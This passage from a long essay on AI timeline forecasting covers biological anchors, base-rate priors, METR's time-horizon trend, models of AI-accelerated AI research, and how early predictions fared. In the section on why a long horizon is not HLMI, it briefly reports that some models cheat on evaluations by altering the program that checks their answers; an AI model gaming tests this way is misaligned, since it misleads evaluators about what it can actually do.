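In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040, with about a 15% chance by 2030. She said most of the change came from thinking more about the question and talking to people, rather than from events in the world. She now works at METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she wrote that the software-engineering forecasts she made that January already felt much too conservative.

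### A lifetime of computation

Companies have already trained models with more computation than a brain does in growing up, so the lifetime anchor is the easiest to test. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, and at Carlsmith's central speed the sum is

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra multiplied this figure by about 1,000, because people's inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts and because AI models need more data than a person ever sees. She then ruled out very low requirements, reasoning that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. These adjustments produced the 10^28 in the table.

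The unadjusted figure is still useful for comparison. Training a network takes about six FLOP per connection for every token of text, so Llama 3.1, with 405 billion connections and 15 trillion tokens, needed about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, so the one below is an estimate. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) quotes it from a chatbot's summary of Epoch AI's work, which makes it less certain than the others.

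| Model | Year | Training FLOP | Brain lifetimes (10^24 FLOP each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, which plays the game StarCraft | 2019 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| PaLM, a Google LLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36 |

None of these models was human-level by any widely accepted definition. One possible reason is that the brain performs more than 10^15 FLOP per second. At 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, a lifetime takes 10^26 FLOP, and none of the four models used that much. Another is that today's learning methods get less out of each FLOP than the cortex does. The missing abilities may also depend less on the amount of computation than on what the model is trained to do, as Marblestone's theory that the brain has many goals would suggest.

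Comparing Llama with a child helps separate these explanations. By age 13, a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second has done about 4 × 10^23 FLOP and heard at most 100 million words. That is about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per word, more than 1,000 times the roughly 3 × 10^12 per word used to train Llama. Much of the child's computation was for seeing and moving, so the figure overstates how much thought a child gives to each word.

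Llama, then, used only about 90 times as much total computation as the child, and if the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP per second, they used about the same amount. The cortex clearly learns from less data than an LLM, but it's much less clear that it uses less computation. Perhaps it learns more from each experience partly by processing it for longer. Engineers could try the same thing without knowing the cortex's learning rule. The winner of the first BabyLM contest did something similar by going over its 100 million words many times.

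Cotra's adjusted figure of 10^28 FLOP has held up only slightly better than 10^24. Her figure assumes the algorithmic efficiency of 2020. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox reports Epoch's finding that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. After four years at that rate, Llama's training run was equivalent to about 80 times as much computation at 2020 efficiency, or 3 × 10^27 FLOP. On the same trend, the largest runs would have passed 10^28 by about 2025. If human-level AI needed only this much computation with ordinary deep learning, somebody should probably have built it by now.

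### What if the design is different?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks the method is mistaken. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they understand about making minds, and how much computing power it takes to build AGI at each level of understanding. Moravec graphed only the first, and a forecaster who doesn't know the other two can't get a date from his graph.

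Yudkowsky also thinks that people who knew what they were doing could match the brain with much less computation than it uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can recognise a face quickly only by having huge numbers of neurons work at once. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence each second. It can imitate parallel work by doing the pieces in turn, but slow parts working in parallel can't in general imitate a long sequence of fast steps. Some tasks that take the brain a lot of computation should therefore take a chip very little.

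*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that Cotra's argument doesn't depend on deep learning being the method that works. She thought her median was useful even if transformative AI came about in a very different way. Training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. If somebody finds a cheaper way, it will arrive sooner.

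That is a good answer to the objection that she ignored other designs, but it also suggests that her median was too late. Suppose the brute-force approach has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2050, and some other approach has an independent 30% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds by then is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%, so it must reach 50% before 2050. Cotra could reply that regulation and other obstacles missing from her model would push the date later. She thought that leaving out these obstacles made her probabilities for the next few years too high, while leaving out other approaches made her probabilities for later decades too low.

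### What if the design is the brain's?

Byrnes, by contrast, thinks the lifetime anchor deserves far more than 5% weight if AI turns out to work like the brain. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from deep learning, which people could understand but haven't yet discovered.

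Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor partly because it conflicted with how much data existing networks need. Byrnes replies that this pattern describes deep learning, and a different algorithm could need a different amount. Cotra also argued that 10^24 FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2019, so some rich company would already have trained such a model if it worked. Byrnes answers that no company could have done so because nobody knows the algorithm yet.

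Byrnes also rejects Cotra's factor of 1,000 for the inefficiency of machines. He thinks Carlsmith's conversion of neurons into FLOP already allows for chips being worse than brains. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, a machine doing 10^15 FLOP per second uses 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 would count the same disadvantage twice. This argument is convincing about hardware, but part of Cotra's factor was for machines learning from data less efficiently than people do, which Carlsmith's figure doesn't cover. Byrnes can leave that part out only because he assumes that the machine learns by the brain's algorithm.

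He expects the factor to end up well below one. Suppose the brain uses a ring of 30 neurons to produce a steady rhythm. A program could simulate every neuron and connection in the ring, or it could produce the same rhythm with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. Someone who understood the brain's algorithm could take many such shortcuts.

Under these assumptions, Byrnes thinks there is at least a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million, and that mature, large-scale systems would follow within ten years of the discovery. He allows three to six years to build the software tools, because deep learning took about seven years to go from its 2012 breakthrough to GPT-2. A training run of 10^24 FLOP might take 140 days, if engineers could spread it over as many chips as they did for AlphaStar.

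If Byrnes is right, computers have been fast enough for years, and the lifetime anchor no longer gives a date. The date depends on when somebody finds the algorithm, which can't be predicted from trends in computing power. Byrnes bases his own range of 2030 to 2050 on his judgment of how long discoveries take. We could still infer from the anchor that, once the algorithm is found, a shortage of computers wouldn't delay anyone for long.

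### Which inputs were wrong?

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using figures from Crox's review of the model's successor. He concluded that she was roughly right about prices and spending but badly wrong about algorithms. She expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch's data showed about 200%. She had also assumed that training runs would stay the same length, but companies have kept making them longer.

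Cotra warned that she had spent less time on the algorithms figure than on any other part of the model. It came mainly from a study of how much computation networks needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. That requirement had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then lowered the rate because transformative AI is a harder target, with no simple test to aim at. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones like AlexNet's, where researchers had already made most of the easy gains. Her adjustment was therefore in the wrong direction, though the original rate would also have been far too low.

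In Epoch's data, the raw computation used in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and better algorithms multiplied that by about three, for a total of 10.7. Alexander writes that Cotra had expected a total of 3.6, but her own halving and doubling times give about 2.5. He probably confused her total with Epoch's figure for raw computation.

In the simplified calculation above, correcting only the algorithms figure moves the date from 2049 to 2035. Using Epoch's figure for total growth moves it to 2031. This supports Alexander's claim that a better estimate of one input would have brought Cotra close to the dates many forecasters give now.

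In Crox's results, however, the brain-based estimate of the computation required affected the date more than the growth rates did. He updated Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which took its training requirement from Cotra's method and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The model originally predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Using Epoch's growth rates moved the date to late 2034, while keeping the old rates and changing only the amount of computation required moved it to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028 in his central case, and about 2030 on average across his scenarios.

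He cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a factor of 5,000. To get the new figure, he guessed that the models of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and extrapolated from there. He admits that the guess is hard to support with data. But if it is roughly right, the number that was supposed to come from the brain was the forecasting model's biggest mistake. Replacing it based the forecast on what AI models can do.

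Alexander defends the anchors by pointing out that the extreme ones cancel out. If you keep only the most plausible one, a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days, the model's dates barely change. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that averaging helps only when the individual estimates are sensible, and doubts that they were. The evolution anchor, for example, consists almost entirely of computation by nematode worms, which had little to do with how people evolved. If you multiply five guesses that are each off by a factor of about two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of only four or five. But the possible values of Cotra's horizon alone span a factor of a billion. Alexander's point shows that the extreme anchors have little effect on the average, but it doesn't show that the middle one is correct.

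In a comment that Alexander published in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out a problem with Cotra's comparison between brains and machines. She had estimated that AI methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, based partly on how dialysis machines compare with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, although AI methods would have changed enormously in between. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year, they improve 300-fold in about five years, so comparisons that give nearly the same answer decades apart are a poor guide to how efficient AI methods were in 2020.

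Training computation may also be becoming a worse measure of progress. Each new GPT model used to take about 100 times as much as the one before, but by the estimates in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, GPT-5 took less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Much of the improvement came from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Alexander considers this too small a change to upset a forecasting model that spans twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter on the reply adds that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so companies can't keep increasing it as they did training. Still, with the same training, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its private reasoning, a difference that no forecast based only on training FLOP could have predicted.

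*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* concludes too early that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right. Her figure for algorithms has proved wrong, but her date can't be shown wrong yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived and 2050 is a long way off. Alexander says that only people who think current methods won't work still find dates as late as the 2050s plausible. But the LEAP experts' median for AGI is 2050, even excluding the chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

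The spread of her forecast is easier to criticise. Her model gave only a 10% chance by 2031, which is around the median in the corrected versions. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. If Cotra had used a range for each, the model would have given early dates more probability, and she would have had a strong hint that she needed to spend more time on the algorithms figure.

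## What dates follow from past trends and base rates?

Models based on the brain's computing power need many uncertain inputs, so some forecasters start from the history of AI instead. The simplest method uses only the number of years people have tried to build AGI without succeeding. Other methods extend the trend in what AI models can do, and some also account for AI speeding up AI research. The resulting dates range from 2027 to almost the end of the century.

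### Seventy years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson asked what chance of AGI someone should expect if they knew little about AI except how long researchers had been working on it. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. As Epoch AI explains, his basic model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p.

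The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases. Before the first trial, treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)^n, which is 1/(n + 1). If n trials have already failed, the chance that at least one of the next m succeeds is

1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1).

AI researchers usually date their field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Given seventy years of failure since then, the chance that AGI arrives in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%, and the chance that it arrives by 2097 is 50%. This calculation is almost the same as Lindy's law, which Alexander applied to the wait for a new method.

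The answer depends heavily on when the trials began and what counts as one.

| Trial | Counting from | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 1956 | 12% |
| A month | 1956 | 12% |
| A year | 1651, when Thomas Hobbes described reasoning as calculation | 3% |
| A year | 2012, when deep learning had its breakthrough | 40% |
| A fixed amount of research, if research doubles every ten years | 1956 | About 50% |

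Switching from years to months hardly changes the forecast, because it divides the past and the future in the same way, but counting research instead of time changes it a lot. If research doubles every ten years, the next decade will contain about as much of it as all earlier decades combined. Davidson tried versions that count researchers' working years and the computation used to develop AI.

Laplace's rule also gives an implausibly high chance of success at the start. With no failures yet, the chance for the first year is 50%, so somebody using the rule in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 1957. Davidson therefore chose the chance for the first trial separately. If it is one in 100, for example, the chance for the next ten years drops from 12% to 6%. His central estimate in 2021 was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other reasonable choices gave 1% to 18%.

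The method implausibly treats every year as the same kind of trial. Nobody could have built AGI on the computers of 1960, so the failure to build it then is weak evidence about the chance in 2030. The method is more useful as a starting point, which a forecaster should then adjust for what AI can already do. Because its figures are low, much of the case for an early date has to come from that other evidence.

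Davidson's basic model needs no assumption about whether AI lacks an ingredient such as cortex-like learning, because a missing ingredient is one possible reason for a low p. In one extension, AGI requires several separate achievements, and a new way of learning could be one of them. He also considers assigning some probability to AGI being impossible to build.

### A trend measured in human hours

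METR's method uses much more evidence about AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The tasks are mostly in software engineering and AI research. The shortest take a person about a second. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus describes one of the longest, in which the model has to write code that matches payments across currencies and time zones without counting any twice. Human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

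METR times people with relevant experience and takes the average of their successful attempts as the length of the task. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for short tasks to near zero for long ones. One way to write it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

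where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 12 hours and b is 0.86. The model succeeds at 50% of 12-hour tasks, 36% of 24-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take 2.4 hours, so its 80% horizon is 2.4 hours.

METR plotted the horizons against the models' release dates and found that the horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with more long tasks and got a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

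Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 167 times as long, and

log₂(2,000/12) ≈ 7.4 doublings.

At 89 days per doubling, a model would reach a horizon of one working year in late 2027. At four months per doubling it would take until mid-2028, and at seven months until mid-2030.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." At four months per doubling, starting from 5 hours gives the end of 2028, and starting from 66 hours gives autumn 2027. These dates are about 15 months apart, closer together than the dates given by the fastest and slowest doubling times.

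The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those, while the other 26 times are estimates.

The trend held up when the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included (*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at four months per doubling, that would move the dates by only about five months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger programmers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could affect the doubling time.

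William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with human time after 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023 and OpenAI o1's was 40 minutes in December 2024, so models made the easier gain between those dates. A trend line that starts in 2024 includes part of that gain, so a doubling time of 89 days may be too short for longer tasks.

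### Why a long horizon isn't HLMI

A model with a horizon of 2,000 hours would still fail at half of the year-long tasks, which would make it useless for many jobs. On the example curve above, a model with a 12-hour horizon reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. Reaching 99% reliability on 12-hour tasks would take 7.7 more doublings, slightly more than the extrapolation from 12 hours to a working year. HLMI also has to do physical tasks and cost less than human workers, and METR's chart measures neither.

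The horizon also depends on how evaluators score cheating. Some models try to get a good score without doing the task, for instance by changing the program that checks their answer. Suppose a model solves four out of ten tasks, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator leaves out the three cheating runs. If cheating had the same effect at every task length, counting it as success instead of failure would multiply the horizon by about four on the example curve.

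Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are too unlike real work. A computer can mark all of them, none involves cooperating or competing with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. He also criticises METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR had listed the differences between its tasks and real ones, but that doesn't make the extrapolation more reliable. If models are improving mainly at tasks a computer can mark, the chart could keep rising while they stay poor at other tasks.

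Marcus doubts that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty for AI at all, since a model can write complicated code and still miscount the letters in a word. Fithian's result partly answers this objection by showing that human time does track difficulty for AI across METR's tasks, although unevenly. This result doesn't show that the same relationship would hold for tasks outside software.

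METR's defenders have several replies. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, though it warns that much of the data is less reliable. Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, considers METR's software tasks some of the hardest and best available. She works at METR, but most other tests can't place models as different as GPT-2 and Opus 4.6 on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defends the chart but rejects a popular reading of it. In 2025 the newsletter concluded that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

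METR has also made the test harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its newest results, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. But models did worse when the work needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

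Results from actual workplaces are less impressive than METR's chart. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used internal figures from two AI companies to estimate the length of task that agents complete with 80% success. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

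Part of this gap arises because METR times people who know the field but not the project. Its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, compares them to new hires. Someone who already knows the project can be much faster, perhaps by as much as ten times according to Naam, so the same task counts as a shorter one inside a company.

A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, so it doesn't by itself refute the forecast. Naam knows this, and his more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

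OpenAI's own figures are more mixed. Its *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026 agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could manage at a 23% success rate at least doubled in seven months. Naam could still be right about the 80% level if agents are getting better at long tasks while often failing at short ones.

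The table shows when a horizon would reach 2,000 hours from three starting points. The second is the 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours that METR measured for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, METR's tasks | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, METR's tasks | 9.3 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
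| 16 minutes at 80% success, OpenAI's own work | 12.9 | Late 2029 | Early 2031 | Spring 2034 |

Even the last row gives earlier dates than most surveys do for human-level AI, so the objections to METR's tasks don't by themselves justify a date in the 2050s. A date that late requires the trend to slow down.

A straight extrapolation assumes that nothing, such as a missing ingredient, will slow the trend. If long projects require the continual learning that models lack, the trend should slow somewhere between 12 and 2,000 hours. METR's tasks have mostly been too short to show whether it will.

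### When AI does the research

The AI Futures Project's model allows the doubling time to change. It uses METR's trend to estimate when AI will be able to take over the programming in AI research. The extra programming lets the laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better methods and, in turn, AI that is better at research. Eventually AI also takes over the choice of which experiments to run. This feedback is the beginning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.

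Each improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows the feedback, and laboratories may run short of computers for experiments, which would slow it further. The date depends on how strong the feedback is compared with these two obstacles.

A toy calculation, much simpler than the actual model, shows how sensitive the model is to how much research speeds up. Suppose the first doubling of the horizon from 12 hours takes four months, and each doubling makes the next one 35% harder but speeds up research by 50%. Each doubling then takes 1.35/1.5 = 0.9 times as long as the one before. The 7.4 doublings to a working year take about 22 months, instead of 30 at a constant four months each, and end in late 2027. If research gets only 23% faster each time, the factor is about 1.1, and the same doublings take 41 months and end in July 2029.

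In the long run the difference is much greater. With a factor of 0.9, the total time for all future doublings is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 40 months,

so the horizon would become infinite by mid-2029. Nothing real can do that, so some limit would have to stop it first. With a factor of 1.1, progress continues but keeps slowing down.

The actual model has more parameters, and a few of them largely determine its dates. One is the horizon AI needs to replace a laboratory's programmers, which could be months or many years of human work. Others are the current doubling time and whether later doublings come faster or slower. Once AI has replaced the programmers, the speed of progress depends mostly on how much extra labour helps when the supply of computers is fixed, and on how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments.

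The AI Futures Project updated its forecast in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, responds to the update in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. He sees a little under a 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He says he disagrees with the Project about this, so its median for that milestone seems to be no later than 2027. That milestone is not HLMI, though the Project would expect the other abilities to follow quickly.

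A simpler model gave a date about five years later. In February 2026, METR published a forecast by its researcher Thomas Kwa that AI would automate 99% of AI research by around 2032. METR (2026) describes Kwa's model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, so similar reasoning can lead to quite different dates. Kwa made his forecast before METR had seen inside an AI company.

### Has the feedback started?

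The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is already speeding up the company's research. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests into an index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated an overall speed-up of about 2 times, possibly as little as 1.3 or as much as 3.

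Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused it. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from using AI, the index would have risen about 1.2 times as fast without AI.

The result surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic had set a threshold of two years of progress in one year, and said in August that it didn't believe its models had reached it. After reading the report, Cotra thought the models had reached that threshold.

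Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to mark, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one of those inputs, training computation, so both findings could be partly right.

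A twofold speed-up also doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself. If AI doubled the speed of research and then gave no further speed-up, progress would be faster but wouldn't keep accelerating. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. They certainly make it less likely, but a few months of results from one company can't show much about whether the acceleration will continue.

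Anthropic's staff offer a clue about what may be holding it back. In informal polls, they estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. But even if they were accurate for some kinds of work, they would be compatible with a company that moves only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish. The whole then takes

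0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time. Doing the 55% instantly would raise the overall speed only to 2.2 times the original. For much more acceleration, AI has to shorten the remaining 45%.

People still do much of that remaining work. METR found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but in only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run its models. OpenAI says people remain central to its research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

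All this suggests that the feedback has begun but still depends on people. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 requires this to change within about a year. That is possible, given how quickly agents improved in 2026, but the published evidence doesn't make it the most likely outcome.

The model also has no separate step for a discovery that current methods might need, such as a way to learn from experience as the cortex does. Its users can allow for one only by widening the ranges of other parameters or moving the final date. AI systems might make the discovery themselves, and if Byrnes is right that experiments on small models could reveal the method, a shortage of computers might not hold them back much. But they would have to choose good research directions, and METR's failed test designs suggest that models are still weak at this, so the feedback may help least with the discovery that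 sceptics think AI needs.

A forecaster can include this doubt explicitly in her estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods aren't enough. She gives automated AI research a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if they are enough, and a 10% chance if they aren't. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%.

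## How have long-range predictions turned out?

For about seventy years, people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Many of the predicted dates have passed, but the forecasts are hard to grade. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), Muehlhauser describes trying to learn from old long-range forecasts of many kinds. He found that forecasters often wrote too vaguely to be judged and seldom said how confident they were. Even for precise forecasts, the facts needed to check them could be hard to find. Early AI forecasts have the same faults, and it would be unfair to count the vague ones as wrong.

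### Simon, Minsky and Good

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer, made the best-known early predictions in a 1957 talk and published them the next year with Allen Newell. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that there were four, none of them about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He expected all four to come true within ten years.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints part of Simon's talk. Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also expected a computer to write music that critics would find beautiful, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

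He was wrong about chess by thirty years, since IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. He was wrong about the theorem too, but it's harder to say by how much. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the 1930s, but people had come up with the conjecture, and its importance is debatable. Psychologists wrote some of their theories as programs, but not most.

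Simon's music prediction is too vague to grade. In the same talk, he said that a computer in Illinois was already composing music and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting. If one judge's opinion is enough, the prediction had already been met when he made it.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources, doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. That is still consistent with machines that could do every job but would be better employed on some than on others, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary may leave the typing to him because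 her time is worth more in court. Simon was wrong on either reading, because the computers of 1980 couldn't do most kinds of work.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but he had said only that it "may", so the prediction could not be proved wrong. In 1967 he made a firmer prediction, that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that deadline passed in the 1990s without the prediction coming true.

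Minsky probably didn't make the most extreme prediction attributed to him. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Minsky later said he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who guessed that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years, a range that extends into the 24th century.

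The mathematician I. J. Good made more precise predictions and revised them publicly. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, meaning one far better than any person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years. All those years have passed without such a machine. The 1965 forecast counts least against him, because "more probable than not" allows for failure almost half the time.

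In his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good also wrote that the machine's designers would need to understand more about "the human brain or human thought or both", so his early dates assumed that this understanding would come quickly too. According to one of the histories that Muehlhauser read, early AI researchers also knew they didn't understand how people think, and most expected to solve the problem within years.

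Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made a better prediction in 1963. He wrote that simulating the brain's networks had a long-range future, but that he didn't expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Backpropagation became widely known 23 years later, and deep learning took off almost fifty years after his prediction.

Ordinary researchers were also more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The 50 years ended in 2022, so more than half of the respondents guessed too early, but the largest group was right.

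### Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec's forecast of human-level AI by 2010 failed, even though computers improved faster than he expected. The fastest machines passed his figure for the brain, 10^13 operations a second, by 2002, and the fastest computer of 2010 ran at more than 200 times that figure. Muehlhauser reports that in 2009 Moravec guessed a computer equivalent to the brain would cost $1,000 in another 20 to 30 years. Graphics cards cheaper than that had reached his 1988 figure for the brain by 2017, so the price of computing can't be what delayed the machine he predicted.

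One of Ray Kurzweil's "key (and consistent) predictions" is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, three years from now. Whether he is right will depend on the rules of the test. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. No program could do that in 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. So a machine has passed Turing's version, about 25 years late. Kurzweil has a bet on his prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under harder rules that give each judge two hours with the machine.

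### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

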